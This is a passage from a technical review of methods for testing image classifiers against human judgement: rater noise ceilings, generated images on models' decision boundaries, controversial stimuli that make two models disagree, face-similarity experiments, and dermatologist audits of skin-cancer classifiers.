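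With ten raters and two labels, the estimates differ only on images that split the raters 5 to 5. For each rater, the other nine then favour the opposite answer by 5 to 4, so the low estimate is 0% on these images. The high estimate is 50% because of the tie. The 2.2-point gap therefore implies that about 4% of the images split the raters evenly.

The researchers built each image so that two classifiers gave conflicting answers. Each classifier matched people's answers about half the time on the images that targeted it, no better than chance. Agreement was still only 45% to 55% on images where all raters gave the same answer, so disagreement among people cannot explain the gap between the classifiers' answers and people's.

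Other tests correlate a model's scores with people's average ratings. The ceiling then depends on k, the number of ratings per image, and on r, the reliability of a single rating:

ceiling = √(k · r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r))

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports an r of 0.138 for judgements of how safe a place looks. At that value, a model's correlation with the ratings can reach at most about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The same kind of limit applies to the face study, where each same-person rate comes from ten people, so even a model that matched the population perfectly would not have reached a correlation of −1.

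### Are models uncertain where people disagree?

If models were uncertain about the same cases that divide people, a tester could find those cases without asking anyone. Singh and Pakrashi checked whether they are, using eight image classifiers and two sets of ordinary pictures. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human answers for each CIFAR-10 test image, and FER+ has up to ten for each photograph of a facial expression.

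The rank correlation between a model's entropy and people's entropy was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Rank correlation compares only the order of the images, from least to most uncertain. All eight classifiers gave the same answer on 78% of the CIFAR-10H images that people disagreed on.

That last figure overstates the problem, because Singh and Pakrashi count an image as dividing people even if only one rater dissents. If each of 51 raters pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, about 40% of unambiguous images would have at least one dissenter. The correlations are better evidence, since a single dissenter barely changes the entropy.

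One explanation is that standard training, with one label per picture, gives a classifier no information about which pictures are ambiguous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports a related problem with calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence so that, for example, 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right. After calibration against majority labels on CIFAR-10H, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy measured against individual people's answers was still 4 to 5 percentage points. Methods that took people's disagreement into account reduced the gap to less than 2 points.

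### Digits on the boundary

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits on the decision boundaries of neural networks and then tested whether people disagreed about them. They used a diffusion model, which they steered in two ways with the gradients of five digit classifiers.

Uncertainty guidance looks for an image on which one classifier is evenly split between two digits, such as 3 and 7:

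loss = H(p, q)

Here p is the classifier's set of probabilities and q is the target, which gives 0.5 to each of the two digits. H is the cross-entropy, the sum of −q · ln p over all digits, which is lowest when p equals q. A classifier that gives 0.5 to both digits has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "7" has a loss of 1.20.

Controversial guidance looks for an image that one classifier confidently labels 3 and another confidently labels 7:

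loss = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂)

The target q₁ puts all the probability on "3", and q₂ puts it all on "7". If each classifier gives its target digit a probability of 0.9, each adds about 0.105 to the loss, for a total of about 0.21. If the second classifier instead gives "7" only 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.41.

Neither loss prevents the generator from producing a scribble. The researchers therefore asked 400 people whether generated images were digits, discarded the answers of 124 who did badly on ordinary digits, and trained a network to predict the remaining answers. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers, and the researchers added the network to the search. This shows that a search can use predicted human answers, although the network predicts only whether people will see a digit, not which one.

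The final set had 20,000 images, half from each kind of guidance. In the main experiment, 400 participants each identified the digit in 500 images, choosing from 0 to 9. The researchers excluded 154 people who got fewer than seven of ten ordinary digits right. That left 246 people and 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, or about six answers per image. The researchers call this dataset variMNIST.

They sorted the images by how people divided between the two target digits.

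| Outcome | Share choosing either target | Share choosing the less popular target | Example with six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | At least 80% | At least 10% | Three "3", three "7" |
| Bias | At least 80% | Less than 10% | Six "3" |
| Failure | Less than 80% | Any | Two "3", two "7", two "8" |

Success and bias together accounted for nearly 80% of the images, so people usually saw one of the intended digits. But the definition of success is generous, since one answer in six (17%) is enough. An image that five people read as a 3 and one as a 7 is a success, even if that one person pressed the wrong key. The screening also kept participants who had misread three of the ten ordinary digits.

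Other results suggest that much of the disagreement was real. People took longer over images with higher entropy (the rank correlation was 0.55), and successes were concentrated on digits that look alike. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9 were successes, compared with less than 3% of those between 7 and 8. Although all the images came from the boundaries of neural networks, people disagreed about somewhat more than half of them and were nearly or completely unanimous about the rest.

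### Teaching a network where people disagree

Wei and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on a mixture of ordinary digits and variMNIST. For one network, VGG, the rank correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74. On average, the networks became about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's answers, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

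The starting figure of 0.08 probably understates how well VGG's uncertainty would track people's on ordinary digits. For the controversial half of the dataset, the researchers kept only images on which both classifiers were more than 90% confident. VGG was therefore confident about many images selected because another network classified them differently, and people disagreed about some of those images. The comparison still shows that the regions where a network and people are uncertain overlap only partly, and that a network can learn much of the difference from about six human answers per image.

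Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points of accuracy in predicting that person's answers. Predictions improved for 241 of the 246 participants. These gains suggest that careless clicks don't explain all the disagreement, because a personal model would probably have had little to learn from them.

Wei and colleagues tested this more directly with 18 people in a laboratory. They trained a network for each person, then generated digits that should look like, for example, a 3 to one member of a pair and a 7 to the other. The pair split between the two target digits only about 3 percentage points more often than on the original images, but the share of splits that went in the predicted direction rose by 12 percentage points. People therefore differ in lasting ways that a network can partly predict, and a different group of raters could give a different majority.

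### Facial expressions

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied uncertainty guidance to facial expressions. They generated faces that each fell between two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. Participants saw each face for a fifth of a second and chose one emotion. The researchers kept 66 of 100 participants, who gave 22,450 answers on 1,678 images, about 13 per image.

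Their loss has a weakness, since it multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the target and changes the sign:

loss = −(p₁ · q₁ + p₂ · q₂)

If both targets are 0.5, an even split between anger and fear gives the same loss (−0.5) as complete certainty of anger, so the loss does not favour a tie. To correct this, the researchers kept only images whose scores for both emotions were in the top quarter of the range for ordinary photographs.

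An image counted as a success if more than 25% of people chose each of the two target emotions and more than 60% chose one or the other. Images classed as success or bias again made up nearly 80% of the total. Training the DAN network further on people's answers raised the rank correlation between its entropy and theirs from 0.26 to 0.85. Personalised training added another 1 to 3.5 points of accuracy, depending on the network.

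Deng and colleagues conclude that images on a network's boundary make people more uncertain, but they did not compare these images with ordinary photographs or with faces generated without guidance. People often disagree about ordinary expressions too, and in FER+, raters disagreed on 72% of the test photographs. The short viewing time, a fifth of a second, may also have caused some of the disagreement. To isolate the effect of the boundary, the researchers would have to show ordinary faces for the same length of time.

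### Who the raters are

A 5 to 5 split can mean that everyone finds a case ambiguous, or that two groups each find it clear and give opposite answers. The entropy is 1 either way, so a tester can tell the two situations apart only by recording who the raters are or asking how sure they feel.

With faces, one known source of such differences is the other-race effect, in which people recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. In *Visualizing the Other-Race Effect with GAN-based Image Reconstruction*, Shoura, Walther and Nestor (2024) had 106 East Asian and Caucasian participants judge the similarity of faces from StyleGAN2, the generator in the face study. They identified latent-vector features associated with the effect. The same step in latent space may therefore look larger to one group of raters than to another.

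Wei and colleagues found eight clusters of participants who read ambiguous digits in similar ways. They suggest culture and education as causes but did not measure either. Reznik and colleagues recruited only US residents whose first language was English, so their noise ceiling measures agreement within a fairly uniform group. A more varied panel might agree less, which would lower the ceiling and make the same model look closer to human performance.

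Expertise and familiarity also matter. A marine biologist could identify the animal in some of the shark and ray pictures that confused Mimicry's raters, and a phone's owner knows their face far better than a stranger does. The right panel depends on whose judgement the system is meant to match. For a face-unlock system sold worldwide, a tester would want to report the same-person rate separately for different groups before averaging it.

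Raters also have individual habits, such as saying "same person" whenever they are in doubt. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated how such habits affect comparisons between models. Accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for the safety of chatbot conversations. For toxic comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches. The face study used that arrangement, so one unusually lenient group would have raised the same-person rate throughout its batch.

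### What the question asks

A question that allows only one answer can create disagreement or hide it. Suppose ten raters all think a pair of faces could reasonably be one person or two. If eight of them answer "different people" when in doubt, the vote is 8 to 2, which looks like a clear rejection. If they are evenly split in how they answer when in doubt, the vote may be 5 to 5, which looks like a conflict of opinion. Neither vote shows that all ten agree the pair is ambiguous.

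*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that rate text in place of people. It recommends asking human raters to select every answer they find reasonable. In one test on toxic comments, the model chosen by the usual check against a single correct label performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the paper's method.

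Confidence ratings also help identify the answers people are more likely to agree on. Reznik and colleagues let participants mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. For the certain answers, the lower estimate of the noise ceiling rose to about 93%, so the majority vote of the other raters predicted these answers better than it predicted answers overall.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 864 people arranged six pairs of faces on a scale from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair, instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Strict and lenient raters can put the pairs in the same order, so a rater's strictness does not affect the ranking. But the ranking does not show where people stop seeing one person and start seeing two, which a tester needs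 to know to judge a decision model's threshold.

### How many raters

If the true same-person rate is 50%, the typical error with ten raters is about 16 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes 100 raters. With a fixed budget, more raters per case means fewer cases.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice using five sets of text ratings, on subjects such as toxicity and offensive language. They compared an ideal model, which drew its answers from the same distribution as people, with one whose distribution they had distorted. They then checked how reliably they could tell the two apart with different numbers of items and raters per item. For every dataset, they could do this reliably with at least one way of scoring the models and 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

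The best balance between items and raters depends on the measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty explain that testers who only compare models with the majority answer should generally add items, while those who want to capture the whole range of opinion should add raters. They say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

These simulations concern comparisons between models over many items. A tester who wants to establish that one pair is a false acceptance needs more raters for that pair. Choosing the cases with the largest apparent disagreement also favours those where chance moved the panel's answers farthest from the model's. The tester can correct for this by showing the selected cases to a new, larger group and reporting only that group's answers.

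### AI models as raters

AI raters would be much cheaper, and on some tasks they come close to the noise ceiling. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, with people's average emotional ratings of pictures. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached at least 98% of the ceiling for disgust, sadness, joy and pleasantness, but only 56% to 68% for arousal (how strongly a picture stirs the viewer). People also agreed least about arousal, but the ceiling already accounts for their disagreement.

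Predicting how people will split over a label is harder than matching their average answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict what share of people would give a text a certain label, such as hate speech. They compared reasoning models, trained on problems with a single checkable answer, with ordinary chat models built from the same base. On texts where at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, the reasoning model predicted the split better than the chat model in only 18% of comparisons.

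How the model was asked mattered even more. In 98% of comparisons on the same texts, asking a model directly for the percentage worked better than asking it repeatedly for a label and counting the answers. Running one model ten times is therefore a poor substitute for asking ten people. Ni and colleagues tested only text, using models from early 2025, so newer models may do better and results for images may differ.

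An AI rater that resembles a typical person can still change a result. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a vision-language model labelled generated images that three people had also labelled. In four of five experiments, it agreed with an individual person about as often as two people agreed with each other. With the model's labels, every comparison between conditions kept its direction, but one difference shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

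*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated participants' answers also depend on the prompt's phrasing, the order of the options and the response format. Testers therefore have to check an AI rater with the exact question they plan to use, on cases that people have already rated, including some with close votes.

AI raters may also make the same mistakes as the decision model if both learned from similar pictures, and their agreement would then hide the cases the tester is looking for. Until a check on close votes rules this out, it is safer to use AI raters to remove obviously broken images than to decide what people see in an ambiguous face.

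## Cases built to make two models disagree

A search for disagreement between two models does not need the right answer in advance, whereas a search for one model's errors normally does. If one classifier labels a digit 3 and another labels it 7, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the digit is. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used this argument in *Controversial stimuli* to test models. They searched for controversial cases, inputs on which two models give conflicting answers, and then asked people what the images showed. No set of human answers can agree with both models, so every such image counts against at least one of them.

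People judge each image only once, after the search has finished, so the judgement can be slow and expensive. The search also avoids one of the main problems with starting labels. If it turns a 9 into a neat 4 and both classifiers label it "4", they agree, so the image never enters the test.

The same approach could find false rejections, which the face study could not search for directly. A tester could look for pairs of faces that Dlib rejects and FaceNet512 accepts. Dlib has made a false rejection if most people see one person in a pair, and FaceNet512 has made a false acceptance if most see two.

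### Scoring a disagreement

Suppose the search wants classifier A to answer "7" and classifier B to answer "3". Golan and colleagues score an image by the smallest of four numbers:

score = min(A's confidence in "7", 1 − A's confidence in "3", B's confidence in "3", 1 − B's confidence in "7")

If A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.10 to "3", and B gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.20 to "7", the four numbers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is the smallest, 0.80. If B also gave 0.95 to "7", the last number and the score would both drop to 0.05. The formula uses all four numbers because these classifiers could be confident about several digits at once. Taking the smallest keeps one very confident classifier from making up for an undecided one.

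This search changed pixels rather than latent vectors, following the gradient to increase the score. Golan and colleagues started from random noise instead of a real digit so that any recognisable shape in the result had to come from the classifiers. When the score stayed below 0.85, they tried again from new noise, up to five times, and they accepted a final score of at least 0.75.

### Digits and small photographs

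The first experiment compared nine digit classifiers, which form 36 pairs. The researchers chose 20 controversial images for each pair, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, from 0% to 100%. They could give several digits a high rating, or none.

Most of the nine classifiers had learned only to map images to labels. When the search looked for images on which two of these disagreed, it usually produced patterns in which people could see no digit, although both classifiers were confident. One classifier had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and other non-digits, but it still classified such patterns as digits.

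The classifier that best predicted people's ratings contains a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chooses the digit whose autoencoder accounts best for the image. When the search produced an image on which this classifier and another disagreed, people mostly saw the digit that this one had chosen. Its predictions still fell below the noise ceiling, as did those of the other eight classifiers. On the 100 ordinary digits, it predicted people's ratings less well than the classifiers that had learned only labels.

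In the second experiment, 60 people rated controversial images made for seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. The classifier that best matched their ratings overall was trained both to label images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur. On the controversial images alone, it did not differ significantly from two classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. On ordinary photographs, another classifier did best.

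The instructions for this experiment may have hidden some errors that both classifiers made. In pilot runs, a few participants gave zero to every category unless the image was a natural photograph. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, which they should rate at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. These changes made the answers more informative for comparing the classifiers, but discouraged people from answering that an image showed nothing, which would have counted against both classifiers.

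### A ranking without an error rate

A search for disagreement cannot find an error that all the models share. If two classifiers both label an image as a 4 and nearly everyone reads it as a 9, the disagreement score is close to zero and the search moves elsewhere. A third classifier helps only if it gives a different answer. Two face recognition models that both mistake one child for another could pass this kind of test.

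The winning model may also match people poorly. Kriegeskorte explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that when two models make conflicting predictions, at least one must be wrong, and both may be. He adds that his group usually finds that all its current models are wrong, some less so than others.

Later studies search through a generator, which makes recognisable images more likely. Wei and colleagues did this for digits with their controversial guidance method, and Reznik and colleagues did it for photograph-like images with BigGAN, an adversarial network trained on ImageNet. The BigGAN search used CMA-ES to adjust 128 latent numbers and two more that set the mixture of two classes, such as a lion and a golden retriever. It also shortened any latent vector longer than 11.5, just above the typical length of 11.3. This limits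 the vector as a whole, unlike Maryam and colleagues' clamping.

Their results show why agreement on controversial cases is not an error rate. Each of their four classifiers matched people's answers about half the time, and the average had to be one half. The two classifiers behind each image preferred opposite labels, and participants had to choose one of those labels, so every answer matched exactly one of the classifiers. The average would have been the same whether the four classifiers were excellent or terrible.

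Reznik and colleagues calculated in a simulation that a classifier with the same preferences as people would have scored about 86% to 88%, which would have lowered the others' scores to below 50%. None of the four classifiers came close to 86%, so the test found no winner.

Classifiers that were not used in the search give a better estimate of the gap between models and people. Seventeen such classifiers, all trained to resist adversarial examples, agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. This 14-point gap does not follow from how the researchers built the images, but it applies only to unusual images of this kind. Among the 17, classifiers that were more resistant to adversarial examples did not agree more closely with people.

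### Six networks with one design

Guo and colleagues used controversial cases to investigate which kind of training makes a network judge faces as people do. Their six networks share a design, VGG-16, which has 16 layers, and differ in what they learned:

- Two networks learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated 3D faces.
- Two trained as variational autoencoders, again one on photographs and one on 3D faces.
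- One learned inverse rendering, which means estimating the shape, colouring, pose and lighting from which a graphics program drew a 3D face.
- One learned to recognise objects in ImageNet pictures.

None of these networks decides whether two faces belong to one person, so the researchers measured the distance between the two faces in each pair by summing the squared differences between the activity they cause in one layer of a network. They then compared the order of the pairs by distance with the order in which people arranged them.

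The faces came from two generators. The Basel Face Model builds a 3D head from 199 numbers for shape and 199 for colouring, and the tester sets pose and lighting separately. StyleGAN3, a successor to the generator in the face study, makes photorealistic faces but gives no direct control over pose or background. The researchers ran one experiment with 3D faces seen from the front, one with 3D faces turned 45 degrees apart, and one with StyleGAN3 faces.

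Each stimulus set contained 72 pairs of faces in 12 groups of six. For each experiment, the researchers used 12 random sets and 12 optimised ones, and 12 people judged each set:

3 experiments × 2 kinds of set × 12 sets × 12 people = 864 people

Each person arranged every group twice. The researchers excluded another 253 people who failed a practice trial, finished in under eight minutes or gave inconsistent answers the second time. The noise ceiling therefore describes people who judge faces fairly consistently.

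### The search objective

The search optimises a whole set of pairs at once. In a good set, each network is easy to tell from the other five by its distances alone. To measure this before any people take part, the search treats one network's distances as a participant's answers and checks how well every network predicts them.

A network would predict its own answers perfectly, so the researchers trained several copies of each one from different random starting weights. One copy supplies the answers and another makes the predictions. The "own match" is the correlation between the two copies, averaged over the 12 groups. The "rival match" is the highest correlation that any of the other five networks achieves. The search tries to make this quantity as high as possible:

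utility = −e^(−10 × (own match − rival match))

Suppose the own match is 0.90. The utility then depends on the strongest rival:

rival match 0.95: −e^0.5 = −1.65

rival match 0.80: −e^(−1) = −0.37

rival match 0.40: −e^(−5) = −0.01

Lowering the rival from 0.95 to 0.80 gains 1.28, but lowering it from 0.80 to 0.40 gains only 0.36. The search therefore works mainly on networks it cannot yet separate.

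Nobody knows in advance which layer of a network will best match people. The search therefore takes each of the 96 layers (six networks with 16 layers each) in turn as the source of the answers, and lets every network predict them with its best layer:

objective = average utility over all 96 layers

The researchers used gradient ascent to increase this objective, for at most 1,000 steps. At each step they shifted the images by a few pixels in ten different ways and averaged the results, because participants do not all look at exactly the same spot.

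### Keeping the images face-like

Without limits, the search quickly turns the 3D faces into caricatures. The researchers therefore let it change an unrestricted number a, and passed a converted value to the face model:

value used = 2 × tanh(a)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so setting each of the 398 values to 2 tanh(a) keeps it within two standard deviations of the average face. For example, a = 0.5 gives 0.92 and a = 5 gives 1.9998.

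No such simple boundary separates faces from other images in StyleGAN3's latent space. There the researchers added a term based on a face detector:

total objective = objective + average of ln(probability that the image shows a face)

An image with a probability of 0.99 receives a penalty of only 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of 4.6. But the detector was calibrated on intact faces and on faces cut into squares and shuffled, so it could reject an image that no longer formed a coherent face more reliably than an odd-looking face.

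For each experiment, the researchers generated 36 optimised sets and kept 12. They first removed sets with visible flaws or unnatural faces, then used simulated answers to choose among the rest. A third copy of each network, not used in the search, produced these answers in place of a human participant, and the researchers counted how often the answers identified the right network. Optimised sets identified it more reliably than random sets for all three kinds of face.

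The selection took place before the experiment and used no human answers, so it did not favour whichever network people turned out to resemble. It does affect the comparison with random sets, because the 12 sets show the search's best results, not its typical ones.

The researchers compared people with the copies that had made the predictions during the search. Some of a network's apparent mismatch with people might therefore come from quirks of one copy that the search had exploited. A comparison with the third copy would have ruled this out.

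### The winner changed with the generator

For each participant, the researchers used the layer that best predicted the other participants' judgements of the same set. The table shows how far each network fell below the noise ceiling, first on random sets and then on optimised ones, so smaller numbers are better.

| Network | 3D faces, frontal | 3D faces, turned | StyleGAN3 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
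| Inverse rendering, 3D faces | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.59 → 0.81 |
| Identification, photographs | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.60 → 0.72 | 0.42 → 0.57 |
| Identification, 3D faces | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Autoencoder, photographs | 0.14 → 0.28 | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.71 → 0.84 |
| Autoencoder, 3D faces | 0.19 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Object recognition | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

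No two networks differed significantly on random frontal faces. On optimised ones, the identification network and the autoencoder trained on 3D faces did clearly worse than the other four. Some networks already differed on random faces with turned heads, and optimisation increased the difference. For example, the gap between inverse rendering and the 3D-face autoencoder grew from 0.07 to 0.31.

These numbers are differences between correlations after Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

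z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

A perfect correlation would make z infinite, so the researchers capped r at 0.999999, which gives a z of 7.25. With six pairs, a single swap of two neighbours lowers r to 0.94 and z to 1.76. One perfectly ordered group therefore counts as much as four with a single swap. A gap of 0.31 between two networks could arise if one ordered an extra 6% of the groups perfectly and the other made one swap in each of those groups. The gaps are useful for ranking the networks, but they cannot be read as ordinary differences in correlation.

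The models ranked differently on photorealistic faces. The network trained to identify people from photographs came first of six on random StyleGAN3 faces and shared first place with the object-recognition network on optimised ones. On turned 3D faces, it had come last on the random sets and second to last on the optimised ones. Inverse rendering was among the best models on 3D faces but came fifth on optimised StyleGAN3 faces.

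In an earlier study, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested the same six kinds of network using only frontal faces from the Basel Face Model. Inverse rendering beat all the others on two optimised sets. The researchers cautioned that this network had an advantage because it had learned to undo the process that produced the test faces, and they planned a test with another generator. In the newer study, the inverse-rendering network's lead over three of the others was no longer significant, even on frontal 3D faces.

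However, similarity between training and test images cannot be the whole explanation, because the autoencoder trained on photographs was among the best networks on 3D faces and the worst on optimised photorealistic ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder has to store low-level details to rebuild an image, and that these details matter less to people when images vary in many ways at once. StyleGAN3 faces, for example, differ in background, which the researchers told participants to ignore.

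Inverse rendering, identification from photographs and object recognition performed best on average across the three experiments, with no significant difference between them. But two of the experiments used the Basel Face Model, so that generator counts twice in the average. If the two generators had equal weight, inverse rendering would be about 0.52 below the noise ceiling and the other two would be about 0.47 below it.

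All six networks stayed below the ceiling in every experiment. The best network on random frontal faces was only 0.14 below it, which a tester could have taken for near-human judgement. The best network on optimised frontal faces was 0.25 below.

### Controls for a test of one model

Three parts of this design would also improve a search that targets a single decision model. One is the random baseline. Each optimised set started from the same random seed as one of the random sets, so comparing the two shows what the search added. Someone testing a single model can likewise show raters the images the searches started from. If the model contradicts most raters on 30 of 100 optimised images but also on 25 of the 100 starting images, the search has contributed little. The face study had a partial baseline of this kind, since its raters also judged the random faces that the optimised ones came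 from.

A developer can also train a second copy of the decision model from different starting weights and leave it out of the search. If the second copy accepts the same wrong pairs, the fault probably comes from the training data or method, and retraining in the same way will not remove it. If it rejects them, the fault is probably specific to the first model's weights. An outside tester usually cannot train such a copy. Models from other developers are a weaker substitute because they also differ in data and design.

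The remaining control is to repeat the search with a generator of a different design. All the faces in the face study came from StyleGAN2, so its results might partly reflect the kind of faces StyleGAN2 makes. A tester could check whether the same groups of people, such as children, again have the most false acceptances. If the two generators give different results, the one whose images look more like those from the system's own camera better predicts how the system will behave in use.

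## What a disagreement between model and people shows

Suppose a search has found 60 pairs of faces that a phone accepts as matches and most people reject. Before changing the model, its developer needs to know what the pairs have in common and whether the model is at fault. The raters may have been wrong, or the generator may have produced faces that no camera would record.

### From single cases to regions

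A developer can learn more about what to change from many failing image pairs that share a property, such as glasses or dim light, than from a single pair. Every generated image has a latent vector, so a tester can look for such groups by checking which failures lie close together in latent space.

Speth and colleagues grouped their failed traffic signs with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves isolated points out. To see whether a group matched the fault they had planted, wrong labels on signs with bright surroundings, they measured how far its centre lay from the average latent vector of such signs:

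distance = largest difference in any one of the 16 latent numbers

For the "No Passing" sign, one group of 385 failures lay only 0.41 from the average, and its centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings. A classifier without the fault had three groups of failures, all more than 1.09 away. The test was favourable because the researchers chose a fault they knew the generator could depict. A developer looking for an unknown fault has no such average to compare with and has to inspect the image at the centre of each group.

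Groups show where the failures are, but not which change leads to them. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2022), looked for directions in latent space along which a classifier gets worse. They trained StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of which they had blurred and covered with noise. They then worked with the numbers that StyleGAN2 calculates from the latent vector to control each of its layers. For each of these numbers they calculated:

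influence = average change in confidence for the correct digit when the number rises slightly

Raising a number with a strongly negative influence usually worsens the classifier's performance, as does lowering one with a strongly positive influence. The researchers took the average image of each digit and changed one influential number at a time until the classifier's confidence fell to 0.50. Of the ten most influential numbers overall, three added noise, three deformed the stroke, three hid part of the digit and one made it fainter.

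Accuracy fell as images moved away from the centre of the correctly classified digits, and it fell faster for a classifier trained on clean digits than for one trained on the blurred and noisy mixture. 3s and 9s were harder than 0s and 7s. But nobody rated the images, and a 3 with part of its stroke missing may be unreadable to people too. To find disagreements, a tester would have to plot people's accuracy along the same direction and look for the range where the classifier fails but people still succeed.

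A tester can also explore the latent space by hand. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) presents LAPEX, a tool that displays the latent space of a variational autoencoder as a map coloured by a classifier's answers. The user picks two points, moves a slider between them, and watches the image and the classifier's answer change. Sixteen computer scientists compared LAPEX with an ordinary map of only real images. On questions about how an image would have to change to get a different label, they averaged 63% with the ordinary map and 90% with LAPEX.

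But the map also misled some of them. In another task, they ranked three regions by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region had overlapping classes, one had a single clear class, and one contained no real images. With LAPEX, nine of the 16 moved the empty region up their ranking, four of them above the region with the single clear class. The generated images in the empty region looked clean, and the classifier was confident about them. Each participant used a different dataset with each tool, which may account for some of the changes. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend clearly marking generated images and showing how far each one is from the nearest real image.

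### Asking dermatologists what changed

In a specialised field, identifying what a model's failures have in common takes an expert. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (published in a journal in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to do this for five classifiers of skin images. The classifiers had to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition.

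For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to redraw a real photograph in two versions, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. Training rewarded the generator for producing realistic images, reaching the intended score, and making changes it could reverse. An earlier version of the technique required each new image to resemble real images with the same score, so the generator could also copy features that the classifier did not use. DeGrave and colleagues required only that the new images resemble real images in general.

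They used dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and ordinary photographs, with a separate generator for each kind. They removed pairs that missed the intended score or had visible flaws, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs:

192 originals × 5 classifiers = 960 pairs

The dermatologists worked separately and saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier was used to make a pair or which image it classified as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and then noted every difference they could see. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, and afterwards mostly chose from a list compiled from those descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

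| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the mark | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| More colours in the mark | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Towards malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
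| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in photographs | Not an established sign |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |
| Pinker image | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards malignant for Scanoma | Not an established sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in photographs, most often for SIIM-ISIC | Not an established sign |

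The dermatologists noted darker pigment in most pairs, so the classifiers' most common sign is also one that doctors use, and it can mislead both. Scanoma classified one harmless mark as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. In another false alarm, Scanoma's answer was based partly on the lack of grooves in the surrounding skin, which no doctor would have relied on.

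Closer agreement with the dermatologists did not mean more accurate diagnosis. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which image of a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at diagnosis.

Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar design, in which a StyleGAN2-based generator learns from an already trained classifier. The researchers applied it to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that could predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

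### The inference to a fault

A tester who concludes from a disagreement that the model is at fault relies on four premises:

1. The model ought to decide as people do.
2. The ratings capture what people expect.
3. The generated cases resemble cases the model will meet.
4. Neither the generator nor the search created the difference.

Each of them can fail while the other three hold.

### Should the model decide as people do?

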